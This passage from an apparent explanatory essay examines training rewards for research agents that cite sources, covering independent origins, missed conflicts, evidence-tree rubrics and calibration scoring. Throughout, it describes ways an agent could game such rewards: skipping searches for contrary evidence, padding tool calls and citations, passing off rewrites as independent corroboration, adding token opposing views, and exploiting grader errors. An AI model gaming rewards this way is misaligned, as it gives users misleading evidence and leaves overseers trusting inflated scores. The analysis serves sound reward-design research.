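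The reward is clearly higher for B than for B2. But it also doubles, from 0.17 to 0.33, when an answer adds the rewrite to A, because two dependent sources fail one step later than a single source. A claim that cites only the official text of a statute would also get 0.17 under this rule, even though one source is enough there.

The treatment of C creates a more serious problem for an agent that chooses its own searches. The agent loses half the reward if it retrieves C and ignores it, but it can get the full reward by stopping after it finds A and B. Finding C can't raise that reward, and it adds ways to fail. The reward therefore encourages the agent to use the evidence it has already found honestly more than it encourages a search for evidence against the claim.

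Zhao and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without letting it search. They gave it a fixed set of documents for each question and trained it only to write the answer. The reward came from a smaller model that they had trained to apply the six steps. That training raised the smaller model's accuracy at assigning the exact label from 38.3% to 83.9%. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions from before and after it was trained with the reward.

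| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2: Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3: Several sources, too few independent roots | 123 | 172 |
| 4: Missed a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5: Combined or attributed evidence badly | 53 | 123 |
| 6: Weighed conflicting sources badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7: Passed every applicable step | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and twice as many answers passed every step. Much of the change came from learning to cite at all. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with independent roots rose only from 57% to 65%. Among those that also passed the independence step, the share that missed a conflict fell from 39% to 35%. These percentages compare different sets of answers, so they are only rough evidence of modest progress on the skills that an ordinary citation reward leaves out.

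The study shows that a developer can train a model on such a reward. The reward did not include correctness, and Zhao and colleagues claim only better use of evidence, so it is unclear whether the answers became more accurate. The data were mainly Chinese and came from one search service.

### Rubrics built from an evidence tree

The rubrics that evolve during DR Tulu's training may never mention C if neither the agent's attempts nor the initial search finds it. *DEEPRUBRIC* describes a way to collect more of the evidence in advance. A language model retrieves documents about a broad topic, divides the topic into narrower questions, and retrieves documents for each one. It repeats this process up to three levels down. The resulting evidence tree has about 55 questions on average, of which 39 are leaves, the questions that the model does not divide further.

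The model then picks about five leaves, combines them into one research question, and writes about seven criteria for a good answer. Of these criteria, 58% concern specific facts and the rest concern reasoning. A second model checks that the criteria match the question and the evidence. For supplement S, one branch might cover favourable trials and another failures, which could lead to C. A criterion could then require the answer to report that a larger trial found no effect, even if the agent being trained had never found that trial.

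The instructions make this more likely. When dividing a topic, the model must include at least one question about alternatives, one about risks or failures and one about quantitative evidence. The instructions for writing criteria also mention handling "ambiguity or counterpoints". But the model could still drop C when it reduces 39 leaves to five.

None of the instructions require a criterion that independent sources agree. The agent's instructions tell it to verify claims across sources, but no part of the reward measures whether it does. Originally, the model could also write criteria with negative weights to penalise misleading claims. The checking model had instructions to treat negative weights as a problem unless they were explicitly justified, and removing them was the main reason for 8.2% of its revisions.

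In a direct test, the researchers changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports. Some changes reversed a negative finding, such as turning "was not replicated" into "was replicated". The original report scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of cases under the tree-based criteria, counting ties as half, compared with 86.8% under criteria based on an ordinary search. This suggests the tree helps a judge notice false statements about evidence. The test did not include reports that left out an opposing study.

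The trained agent matched DR Tulu's average on three research benchmarks, 68.3 to 68.2, using about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. In a shorter comparison with the same training questions, tree-based criteria produced an average of 67.1 and search-based criteria 63.3. These scores measure overall report quality, so they don't show whether the agent looked for more opposing evidence.

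An agent can also earn some of the reward by padding. The full formula is:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The searching score rises with each valid tool call, up to six, whatever the agent looks for. Making six calls instead of one adds 0.083 to the reward, while fully meeting the criterion about C adds 0.071 if the rubric has seven equally weighted criteria. Citing six distinct snippets instead of one can add another 0.013, even if all six come from the same article. The agent will usually need several searches anyway, but searching for "S shortens colds" six times would earn the same 0.083.

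### Paying once for each origin

A more direct approach is to group the cited sources by origin and reward each group. The reward should shrink with each additional origin, because each one usually adds less information and a flat reward would encourage padding. For example, an answer could earn 1 point for the first origin whose finding it reports accurately, 1/2 for the second, 1/4 for the third, and so on.

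| Sentence | Cited passages | Origins counted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S shortens colds. | A | 1 | 1 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B | 2 | 1.5 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B2, if the judge detects the copy | 1 | 1 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B2, if the judge misses the copy | 2 | 1.5 |
| S shortens colds. | A and C | 1 | 1 |
| One trial found an effect, a larger one did not. | A and C | 2 | 1.5 |

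This formula makes B worth finding, and it pays as much for C when the answer reports both results. But a hidden copy earns the same as B and may be much easier to find. Suppose a search for a separate trial succeeds 30% of the time and a search for a rewrite succeeds 90% of the time. If the judge detects a share *d* of the copies, the expected gains are:

search for a separate trial: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

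search for a rewrite: 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − *d*) = 0.45 × (1 − *d*)

Searching for a separate trial earns a higher reward only if the judge detects more than two-thirds of the copies. Text matching alone would probably miss too many, since rewording can defeat it. Training could make this worse by teaching the agent to prefer the kinds of copies that the judge misses. Deducting 1/2 for each detected copy would lower the required detection rate to one-third, but it would penalise honest answers when the judge mistakes one independent source for a copy of another.

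Grouping is easier where good records exist. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, calls for reviewers to link multiple reports of one study. The Aggregator tool uses data from the medical paper database PubMed to group articles that probably report the same registered trial. A judge could use such records to recognise that two papers are about trial A. But the paper treats giving those reports the right combined weight as a separate task, and recognising the shared trial is, as in the paper's title, not enough.

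Information about documents' origins can also make a model discount good evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* cites a finding that such information reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is only about one to three percentage points for a claim with a probability near 50%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer could instead require the model to give a probability for each claim and reward it for being calibrated. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states a confidence of 80%. The Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, provides a suitable formula:

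reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model gets the highest average reward by stating the probability that its evidence justifies. It should therefore give a weakly supported claim a modest probability, however well the claim's one source matches the sentence.

This reward can also favor independent evidence without counting sources. The table uses the earlier example, in which A alone justifies a probability of 0.80. It assumes that the model reads each source, whether or not it agrees with A, and interprets it correctly.

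| Evidence the model reads | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.840 |
| A and a source that copies it nine times in ten | 0.843 |
| A and an independent source | 0.882 |

The independent source agrees with A 68% of the time, which raises the probability to 0.94. When it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.50. Reading the independent source makes the model's stated confidence more accurate on average, which adds 0.042 to the expected reward, about 14 times as much as reading the likely copy. This gives the model a reason to learn which sources are worth checking, even if no judge can identify copies.

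Like the reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, this one needs questions with known answers, so a developer would have to hope that the habit carries over to questions such as whether S works. If a judge instead graded the model's confidence against the cited sources, the judge would again need to recognise B2 as a copy. The model could also raise its score by making only obvious claims, such as that many people catch colds in winter, unless the developer chose the claims or gave separate credit for useful answers.

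*EvidentialRAG* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to decide what kind of answer to give. The system estimates how much evidence each retrieved passage provides and combines the estimates. Depending on the remaining uncertainty, the model answers directly, acknowledges the conflict in its answer, or declines to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, its estimated rate of invented or unsupported content was 34.8%, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method called Corrective RAG. It resolved 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG.

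The system's expected calibration error was 0.122, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. These results suggest that measuring uncertainty can improve answers to ambiguous questions, but they come from the system's design, not from a reward for stating confidence. The system also draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, whose standard rule for combining evidence assumes independent sources. Unless the system discounts copies, B2 could make it more confident than it should be.

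### What these rewards would cost

Rewarding attention to disagreement can produce false balance, which makes a settled question look open. In the study by Cattan and colleagues, asking Gemini to identify the type of conflict before answering raised its score on 115 disputed questions by 37.1 percentage points but lowered it on 161 questions without conflict by 3.7 points. About 43 more answers met the standard in the first group and about six fewer in the second.

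The fall is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, whether the instruction helps overall would depend on what people ask. Leaving the other categories aside, it would spoil more answers than it improved if people asked more than ten settled questions for every disputed one. A training reward could have a larger effect than an instruction, so a developer would need to include many settled questions in the training and penalise invented doubt.

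Token opposition is harder to penalise. An agent could add "some researchers disagree" and cite a weak blog post while leaving out C. The post would support the sentence, and a judge that looks only for an opposing view would accept it. To catch the omission, the judge would need information that better opposing evidence exists. A criterion written from C could supply it, as could an opponent that had found the trial.

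Extra searches take time and money, and a model may make them just to earn the reward. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images and can search for more information. One version of its training rewarded well-matched search queries, but only when the agent's answer was correct. The agent learned to search on nearly every question, including those it could answer without searching. Adding a term for whether a search was necessary reduced the problem. A reward for testing claims would need something similar, so that an agent looks for a second trial of S but doesn't run six searches to confirm the wording of a statute.

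More demanding judgements also create more opportunities for error. Zhao and colleagues' training run made roughly 300,000 calls to the reward model over 200 steps, and the reward model mislabelled about one in six answers on their benchmark. The model being trained could learn to exploit these mistakes, so they propose a check for one such case. If all the supporting documents for a question share one root, no truthful answer should get a label above 3. A higher label means either that the reward model made a mistake or that the model being trained has learned to present copies as corroboration.
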